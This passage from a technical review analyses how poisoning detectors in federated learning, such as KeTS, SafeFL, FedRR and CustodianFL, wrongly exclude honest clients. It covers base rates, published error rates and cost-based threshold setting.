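For label flipping on MNIST, the more uneven split, which made honest clients differ more from one another, raised the number of excluded honest clients from about one to between six and seven out of 120. Detection of reversed gradients improved slightly, and detection of backdoors hardly changed. Detection of label flipping may have suffered most because a client with flipped labels resembles an honest client with a different mix of classes.

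These results are weak evidence about how a single hospital with unusual data would fare, because even in the 90 percent split, each client belongs to a group of 20 with nearly the same mix of classes. In many of the published results, precision equals recall, which happens when a server excludes exactly as many clients as are malicious. Parsa and colleagues seem to have chosen how many clients to exclude based on the true number of attackers, which a real server wouldn't know.

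Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, attribute the poor performance of other defences on uneven data largely to honest outliers that those defences mistake for attackers. Their own method, which doesn't use PCA, compares each client only with its own past. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. After each round the server computes

$$T_t = \max(0,\; T_{t-1} - 0.1\,d_t)$$

where $d_t$ grows as the client's latest update differs more from its previous one in direction or size. If the two updates point in opposing directions, with a negative cosine similarity, trust drops straight to zero and the client leaves for good. The server averages only the clients in the group with the highest trust.

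A hospital that differs from the others can pass this test as long as it keeps differing in the same way. With no attack, the method reached 83.7 percent accuracy on MNIST and 61.3 percent on Fashion-MNIST, almost exactly the same as plain averaging. It therefore excluded either few honest clients or clients whose data added little to the model's accuracy.

Gangwal and colleagues don't count false positives for any method, so their explanation for the other defences' failures is untested. Two of those defences, the trimmed mean and the median, don't flag clients. The others may have lost accuracy because they failed to exclude attackers.

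A client cannot regain lost trust. If an honest client's successive updates have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and lie 0.1 apart, $d_t$ is 0.2, and the client runs out of trust after 50 rounds of participation. The method also expelled attackers when they stopped attacking, because their updates changed direction abruptly. A hospital that corrects a labelling error could be expelled for the same reason. Plain label flipping produces consistent updates, so it would look honest, as Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge.

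### False positives under conspicuous and adaptive attacks

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts errors for several detectors under different attacks. The paper's own method, SafeFL, uses the first 25 or 30 rounds of training to construct 100 artificial examples. The server then measures the loss of each client's model on these examples, clusters the clients by loss and accepts those in the largest cluster. SafeFL doesn't use PCA.

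The published false-positive and false-negative rates appear to be swapped. With 30 percent of clients malicious, the error rates match the reported detection accuracies only when swapped back, so the table lists them that way. The scaling attack enlarges malicious updates, which makes them easy to spot, while in the adaptive attack the attackers tailor their updates to the defence. FLAME clusters the updates, and FLTrust compares each one with an update that the server computes from trusted data.

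| Detector (CIFAR-10) | Honest flagged, scaling | Honest flagged, adaptive | Malicious missed, scaling | Malicious missed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFL with clustering | 0% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| FLDetector | 0% | 13% | 0% | 20% |
| FLAME | 20% | 18% | 7% | 34% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Average of eight detectors | 11% | 17% | 11% | 26% |

When attackers adapted, the detectors' average miss rate for malicious clients more than doubled, and the average share of honest clients flagged rose by about half. With no malicious clients, FLAME flagged 43 percent of clients, and SafeFL with clustering flagged none.

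The effect of heterogeneity was less consistent. FEMNIST contains characters from different writers, so its clients differ naturally. Under the adaptive attack, the eight detectors flagged an average of 22 percent of honest clients on FEMNIST and 16 percent on MNIST. Under the scaling attack, they flagged an average of 13 percent on both. The two datasets also differ in their number of classes and clients, so the gap under the adaptive attack may have another cause.

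The average leaves out a second version of SafeFL, which flags every client whose loss is above the median. This rule must flag about half the clients in every round. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, it would flag at least 20 of the 70 honest ones, or 29 percent. The paper reports 7 percent under the adaptive attack, so the published rates can't come from the rule as described.

Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client only for the current round, arguing that permanent removal could exclude honest clients. By their figures, a server that permanently excluded every client flagged by a typical detector under the adaptive attack would lose about one honest client in six after a single round.

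### Why these results do not form one curve

Ideally, a graph would show the share of honest clients excluded at each level of separation between honest and poisoned clients. None of these studies reports that separation, and they use several substitutes for it.

| Study | Uses PCA | What stands in for resemblance | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues | No | Share of corrupted samples, alpha | AUC for clients and images |
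| Sun and colleagues | Discuss PCA defences | Similarity of generated data to real data | General comparison of detectability |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Yes | Type of attack | Model accuracy |
| Gangwal and colleagues | No | Alpha | Model accuracy |
| Parsa and colleagues | No | Share of a class that goes to its own group | Precision and recall |
| Dou and colleagues | No | Type of attack | Error rates per round |

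Parsa and colleagues' 60 and 90 percent splits have the same variance in class shares as Hsu and colleagues' version of the Dirichlet split with alphas of about 2.2 and 0.3. But a Dirichlet split doesn't create groups of near-identical clients, so an honest client can have 19 close neighbours in one experiment and none in another with the same variance.

The results are also hard to combine. AUC measures ranking without a chosen threshold, whereas precision depends on the threshold and the share of poisoned clients. Model accuracy also depends on the rest of the training. A higher corrupted share can also change the model that produces the scores, as it did for single images in Scott and colleagues' experiments.

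Future studies could avoid much of this problem by publishing each client's score and whether that client was poisoned. Readers could then calculate how far apart the scores of poisoned and honest clients are, and how many honest clients would be excluded at any threshold.

### Does undetectable poison do no harm?

Poisoned clients that a detector misses arguably do little harm, because a client's update must be close to the honest ones if the detector can't distinguish it from them, and so it can hardly damage the average. If so, a server could set a lenient threshold to protect honest clients with little added risk.

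Poison that one signal misses can be obvious to another. In Scott and colleagues' experiments, entropy could not pick out wrongly labelled images, yet these lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.7 to 31.1 percent when eight of ten clients had 60 percent of their labels wrong. Image noise, which entropy did detect, slightly improved accuracy, by less than 1.5 points.

The argument is much stronger when errors are small and have no common direction. Two clients with 20 percent of their labels randomly wrong lowered performance by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on SVHN. In the experiments on eye scans, random label errors also did much less harm than patterned ones at moderate error rates.

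Poisoned clients can move the average further without being detected if their displacements share a direction. In the earlier example with 100 clients, 40 of them poisoned, and 10,000 parameters, PCA could find the poisoned group in one round only if the displacement was about $6.5s$ or more. If the attackers stay at $6s$, they typically move the average by $0.4s$ when their displacements point in unrelated directions, but by $2.4s$ when all 40 share one direction.

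Even $2.4s$ is small beside the honest clients' random noise, which moves the average by about $10s$ per round. But the noise changes direction every round, so over $T$ rounds it adds up to only about $10s\sqrt{T}$, while a constant shift adds up to $2.4sT$. The accumulated shift exceeds the accumulated noise after 18 rounds and is more than three times as large after 200. In real training, honest clients would increasingly pull the model back, so it would probably settle at a biased solution rather than keep drifting.

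Because such an attack persists, it also becomes easier to detect later. If the server pools 20 rounds of updates, PCA can detect displacements as small as about $3.1s$, so it can catch the attackers at $6s$ that screening only the first round would miss.

The "A Little Is Enough" attack does damage with a small, coordinated shift hidden within the normal variation of honest updates. In Parsa and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with the 60 percent split, FedLAW's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent when 10 percent of clients used this attack to 41.6 percent when 40 percent did. Plain averaging reached 44.7 percent with 40 percent attackers, so FedLAW did not help at that level. Parsa and colleagues don't report detection rates for this attack, but the result suggests that FedLAW failed to remove the attackers or removed honest clients instead.

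If poisoned clients lie no further out than some honest ones, Peng and colleagues' lower limit implies that no filter can reliably do much better than plain averaging. The remaining error can be large when honest clients differ widely, so a server may be unable to prevent serious damage.

In a backdoor attack, a malicious client's distance from honest ones doesn't show how much harm it does, because the attack needs to change the model's behaviour only on images with the trigger. In Dou and colleagues' tests on STL-10, another set of photographs, FLTrust missed 30 percent of the malicious clients in a distributed backdoor attack. The model's accuracy was 49 percent, compared with 50 percent without an attack, but the backdoor worked on 70 percent of the targeted images.

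## Federations with few or no poisoned clients

In most of the experiments described so far, between 10 and 50 percent of clients are poisoned. A working federation may have far fewer poisoned clients, or none, and most of the clients excluded by a detector that does well in those experiments could then be honest.

### The same detector at different base rates

Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of poisoned clients and 5 percent of honest ones, and a server applies it to 1,000 clients.

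| Base rate | Poisoned clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 380 | 30 | 93% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 1% | about 10 | about 50 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but when fewer than 5 percent of clients are poisoned, most of the clients it flags are honest. High precision was easy to achieve in the tests with 90 percent of clients poisoned.

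The number of flags is weak evidence of whether any clients are poisoned. If 1 percent of clients are poisoned, the expected number of flags is 59, compared with 50 if all are honest, but the count typically varies by about 7 through chance alone.

If 0.1 percent of clients are poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half the flags to be correct. Experiments with 60 honest clients can't establish a rate that low, because even if a detector flags none of them, its false-positive rate could be almost 5 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 honest clients with no false flags.

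Screening can reduce error even when its precision is low. With ten poisoned clients among 1,000, a distance of 2 between the poisoned and honest means, and variances of 1, the earlier formula gives an error of 0.0014 if everyone is admitted. The detector lowers this to 0.0011 if the 50 honest clients it excludes are chosen at random. But if their mean lies 2 from the honest average, the error rises to 0.012, almost nine times the error without screening.

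Some rules, such as quotas and k-means splits, exclude clients however clean the federation is.

### How common poisoned clients are

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, estimated that attackers who corrupt data could realistically poison at most 0.1 percent of clients in a federation of phones or similar devices, and those who forge updates at most 0.01 percent. Earlier papers on attacks and defences had assumed 20 to 50 percent. Gboard has about a billion installations, so poisoning 25 percent would require 250 million phones. At the paper's price of $25 each, these would cost more than $6 billion, and the attacker would still have to break into their software and avoid detection. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with that much access could make money from bank fraud or ransomware instead.

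These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard, so they probably knew the system well but also had an interest in making it look safe.

Even such small shares can reduce accuracy. When 0.1 percent of clients corrupted their data, plain averaging lost between 0.1 and 2 points of accuracy on three datasets. When 0.01 percent forged updates, it lost 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on handwritten characters, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of plain averaging as highly robust. However, simple defences such as norm bounding, which shortens any update above a fixed length but excludes no clients, kept the loss below one point in most settings even when 1 percent of clients were malicious.

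The share of poisoned clients could be much higher where an attacker can create fake ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes research that assumes less than 1 percent of real devices are compromised from research that assumes more than 10 percent of clients are fake. Fake clients are easy to create because one computer can emulate many phones. Services such as Gboard and Siri have protections against them, but applications built on less secure third-party software may not. A service with many fake clients would do better to verify that each client is a real device, which doesn't require judging anyone's data.

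Recent benchmarks still use high shares of malicious clients. In the *SoK* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues simulated federations of 20 or 50 clients and tested malicious shares of 10, 20 and 48 percent when they varied the share. The lowest is 100 times the 2021 ceiling for corrupted data and 1,000 times the ceiling for forged updates. Zhang and colleagues object that the 2021 study left the effect of larger groups of attackers unclear. This is a fair reason to test high shares, but not to leave out low ones.

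*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports the low estimates. It points out that many studies put a fixed number of attackers in every round, although real servers choose clients at random. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control about 71 of the 100 to have at least four among those picked in 99 percent of rounds.

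### Phones and hospitals

A detector with a 5 percent false-positive rate would exclude 500,000 of 10 million honest phones. Random exclusions would barely affect the model, because the other 9.5 million phones supply plenty of similar data. But the excluded phones may have something in common, such as a minority language, and the model could then work less well for their users. No one could investigate half a million flags by hand to rule this out.

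With 12 honest hospitals, the same detector has a 46 percent chance of flagging at least one. Excluding one hospital removes a twelfth of the data if the hospitals are equally large, and it may remove all the data on some disease.

Attacks are probably rare in such a federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues found corrupted data completely ineffective against plain averaging when the clients were organisations. They consider forged updates unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. But contracts don't prevent miscalibrated scanners or mislabelled data, so faults may well be more common than attacks. If each hospital had a 2 percent chance of a serious fault, only 28 percent of the detector's flags would be correct. With so few clients, the operator could call a flagged hospital before excluding it.

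### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Tests without attackers give some idea of how much unnecessary filtering reduces accuracy. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in two such tests, one by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 clients and uneven data, and one from *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) with ten clients.

| Rule | 1,000 clients | 10 clients |
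|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | 67.3% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 66.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 66.6% |
| DnC | 86.1% | not tested |
| Median | 84.2% | 66.4% |
| Loss-based clustering | not tested | 67.0% |
| Krum | 46.9% | 60.3% |

Most of the rules lost less than one point. DnC, the only one based on PCA, lost half a point. Krum lost far more because it keeps only one update per round. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, lists losses ranging from none on a set of chest X-rays to 3 points on CIFAR-10.

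Permanent exclusion could cost more than these figures suggest, because the rules in the table start afresh in every round.

### FedRR: choosing the false-alarm rate in advance

Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, designed a detector, FedRR, whose operator can decide how often it raises a false alarm when nobody attacks. It relies on honest updates having a low-rank structure, meaning that a few directions account for most of their variation. The server collects all updates from the first 50 rounds, which it assumes are free of attacks, and finds their principal components. In each later round, it:

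1. measures the residual of each client's update, the part that the leading components can't reproduce;
2. ranks the clients by the length of their residuals and converts each rank into a score $Z_t$, which follows a standard normal distribution if all clients are honest and have IID data;
3. updates a running total for each client, $S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t - d/2)$;
4. raises an alarm about the client with the highest total if that total exceeds a threshold $H$.

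The running total is a CUSUM chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control. A single high rank rarely triggers the alarm, but several in a row do. With five clients, $d = 0.5$ and $H = 3.28$, a client that ranks highest in every round gains about 1.15 per round and triggers it after three or four rounds. An honest client ranks highest in only one round in five on average.

Using ranks makes the false-alarm rate predictable because, if the clients' data are IID, every ordering of honest clients is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the updates. The server can therefore find the right $H$ before training by simulating random orderings. Xie and colleagues chose $H$ to give an average of 30 monitored rounds before a false alarm. This figure comes from the theorem and the simulation, and they report no count of false alarms from an actual training run without an attack.

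An average of 30 rounds before a false alarm is short for a policy of permanent exclusion, since many of the training runs described earlier last 200 rounds or more. In a federation of five, the first false alarm would remove a fifth of the clients. Xie and colleagues chose 30 because training took a long time. An operator could choose a longer interval, but detection would then be slower.

In the experiments, one of five clients turned malicious after round 50. With the leading components removed, the alarm came after four or five rounds on average, even when the client had flipped only one label in 250. Monitoring the length of the whole update took about eight rounds to detect corrupted data and 21 or 22 to detect noise added to the model's parameters, not much less than the 30 rounds before a false alarm. The results don't include how often the alarm identified the right client.

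FedRR's guarantee fails for the honest clients most at risk of exclusion. A hospital with unusual patients could have the largest residual in every round, and FedRR would flag it about as quickly as an attacker. Xie and colleagues call the assumption that clients are similar a major limitation. The method also can't screen clients at the start, and a client poisoned from the first round would help define what counts as normal. The only test data were MNIST digits, which Khan and colleagues regard as inherently robust to poisoning.

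### CustodianFL: a filter that usually stays off

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* that attacks are rare in practice, so a defence should normally not interfere with training. In the first stage of their method, CustodianFL, the server computes the cosine similarity of each client's model to that client's previous model and to the last shared model. If every similarity is high enough, the server averages all the models.

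A single low similarity triggers the second stage, in which the server measures how far each client's model lies from the last shared model and removes any client whose distance is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the average. The paper calls this the three-sigma rule. If distances followed a normal distribution, the rule would remove about 0.1 percent of honest clients with $\lambda = 3$, but about 31 percent with $\lambda = 0.5$, the default in the experiments.

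The small threshold of 0.5 suits a federation with many attackers. Among ten clients, the paper's default number, no distance can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations above the average, so a true three-sigma rule could never remove anyone. If four of the ten are attackers at the same large distance, each is only about 1.16 standard deviations above the average. A threshold of 0.5 removes them and keeps the honest clients, whose distances are all below average. In a test of this kind with random model weights, it removed every attacker and no honest clients. Without attackers, however, the same threshold would remove about three of the ten honest clients whenever the second stage ran.

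The first stage therefore must not trigger the second when every client is honest. In the first round, there are no earlier models to compare with, so the second stage always runs. CustodianFL removes models only for the current round, but a server that made those removals permanent would lose about three of ten honest clients immediately. If the first stage mistakenly triggered the second in one of every ten later rounds, CustodianFL would lose about 3 percent of honest updates after the first round.

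Han and colleagues report that the first stage succeeded at least 93 percent of the time with a similarity threshold of 0.5. Four of the ten clients in that test were malicious, so it doesn't show how often a federation with no malicious clients would trigger the filter. They plot accuracy with 0, 20 and 40 percent of clients malicious and describe it as relatively consistent. They don't give figures for the run without attackers or say how many honest clients were removed.

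CustodianFL adds a cryptographic proof that lets clients verify the server's calculation without seeing one another's models. An excluded hospital could use the proof to confirm that the server had applied the exclusion rule correctly, but not that the rule was fair.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on the base rate $\pi$, the cost $C_M$ of admitting a poisoned client and the cost $C_F$ of excluding an honest one. A server that wants the lowest expected cost should exclude a client when the probability that it is poisoned, multiplied by $C_M$, exceeds the probability that it is honest, multiplied by $C_F$. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread and a separation of $D$, the threshold in standard deviations above the honest average is

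$$x = \frac{D}{2} + \frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{C_F\,(1-\pi)}{C_M\,\pi}$$

The first term is the midpoint between the honest and poisoned groups. The second term raises the threshold when poisoned clients are rare or when excluding an honest client does a lot of harm. The table applies the formula to 1,000 clients with the groups separated by 4.

| Base rate | $C_M / C_F$ | Threshold | Honest clients excluded | Poisoned clients missed |
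|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 2.1 | 10.7 of 600 | 11.5 of 400 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.1 | 0.8 of 990 | 2.0 of 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.6 | 5.0 of 990 | 0.8 of 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3.7 | 0.1 of 999 | 0.4 of 1 |

If 1 percent of clients are poisoned and both kinds of mistake count equally, the midpoint threshold of 2 would exclude about 23 honest clients to catch nearly all ten poisoned ones. Admitting everyone would be better, because it makes only ten mistakes. At a separation of 2, the best threshold would catch only about one of the ten, so screening would achieve very little. As the share of poisoned clients approaches zero, the best threshold rises without limit and the server should exclude nobody.

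An operator who can't adjust the threshold can use the same reasoning to decide whether to use the detector at all. At a base rate of 1 percent, the detector from the start of this section is worth using only if missing a poisoned client does more than 5.2 times as much harm as excluding an honest one. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, it must do more than 53 times as much harm.

Treating the harm from each missed attacker and each wrongly excluded client as fixed is a simplification. The squared shift grows with the square of the number of missed attackers, so each additional one does more harm than the last. The harm from excluding an honest client also varies by client. An operator who doesn't know the base rate could calculate the threshold for several plausible values and see whether the decision changes.

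### Evidence from working federations

The detection results in this section all come from simulations that divide public datasets among artificial clients. None of the studies follows a working federation that excluded a client, so they don't show how often honest clients are wrongly excluded in practice.

The nearest evidence is Chen and colleagues' list of nine industrial software platforms, seven of which have no stated defence against poisoning. The other two offer Krum, and one of them also offers a related rule called Bulyan, but that doesn't show that anyone uses these defences. Four of the nine support secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. A server that uses it can't run PCA on individual updates.

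An operator could run a detector for several months without excluding any clients, then investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged clients. This would give a first estimate of the base rate of poisoned clients and the detector's false-positive rate in that federation.
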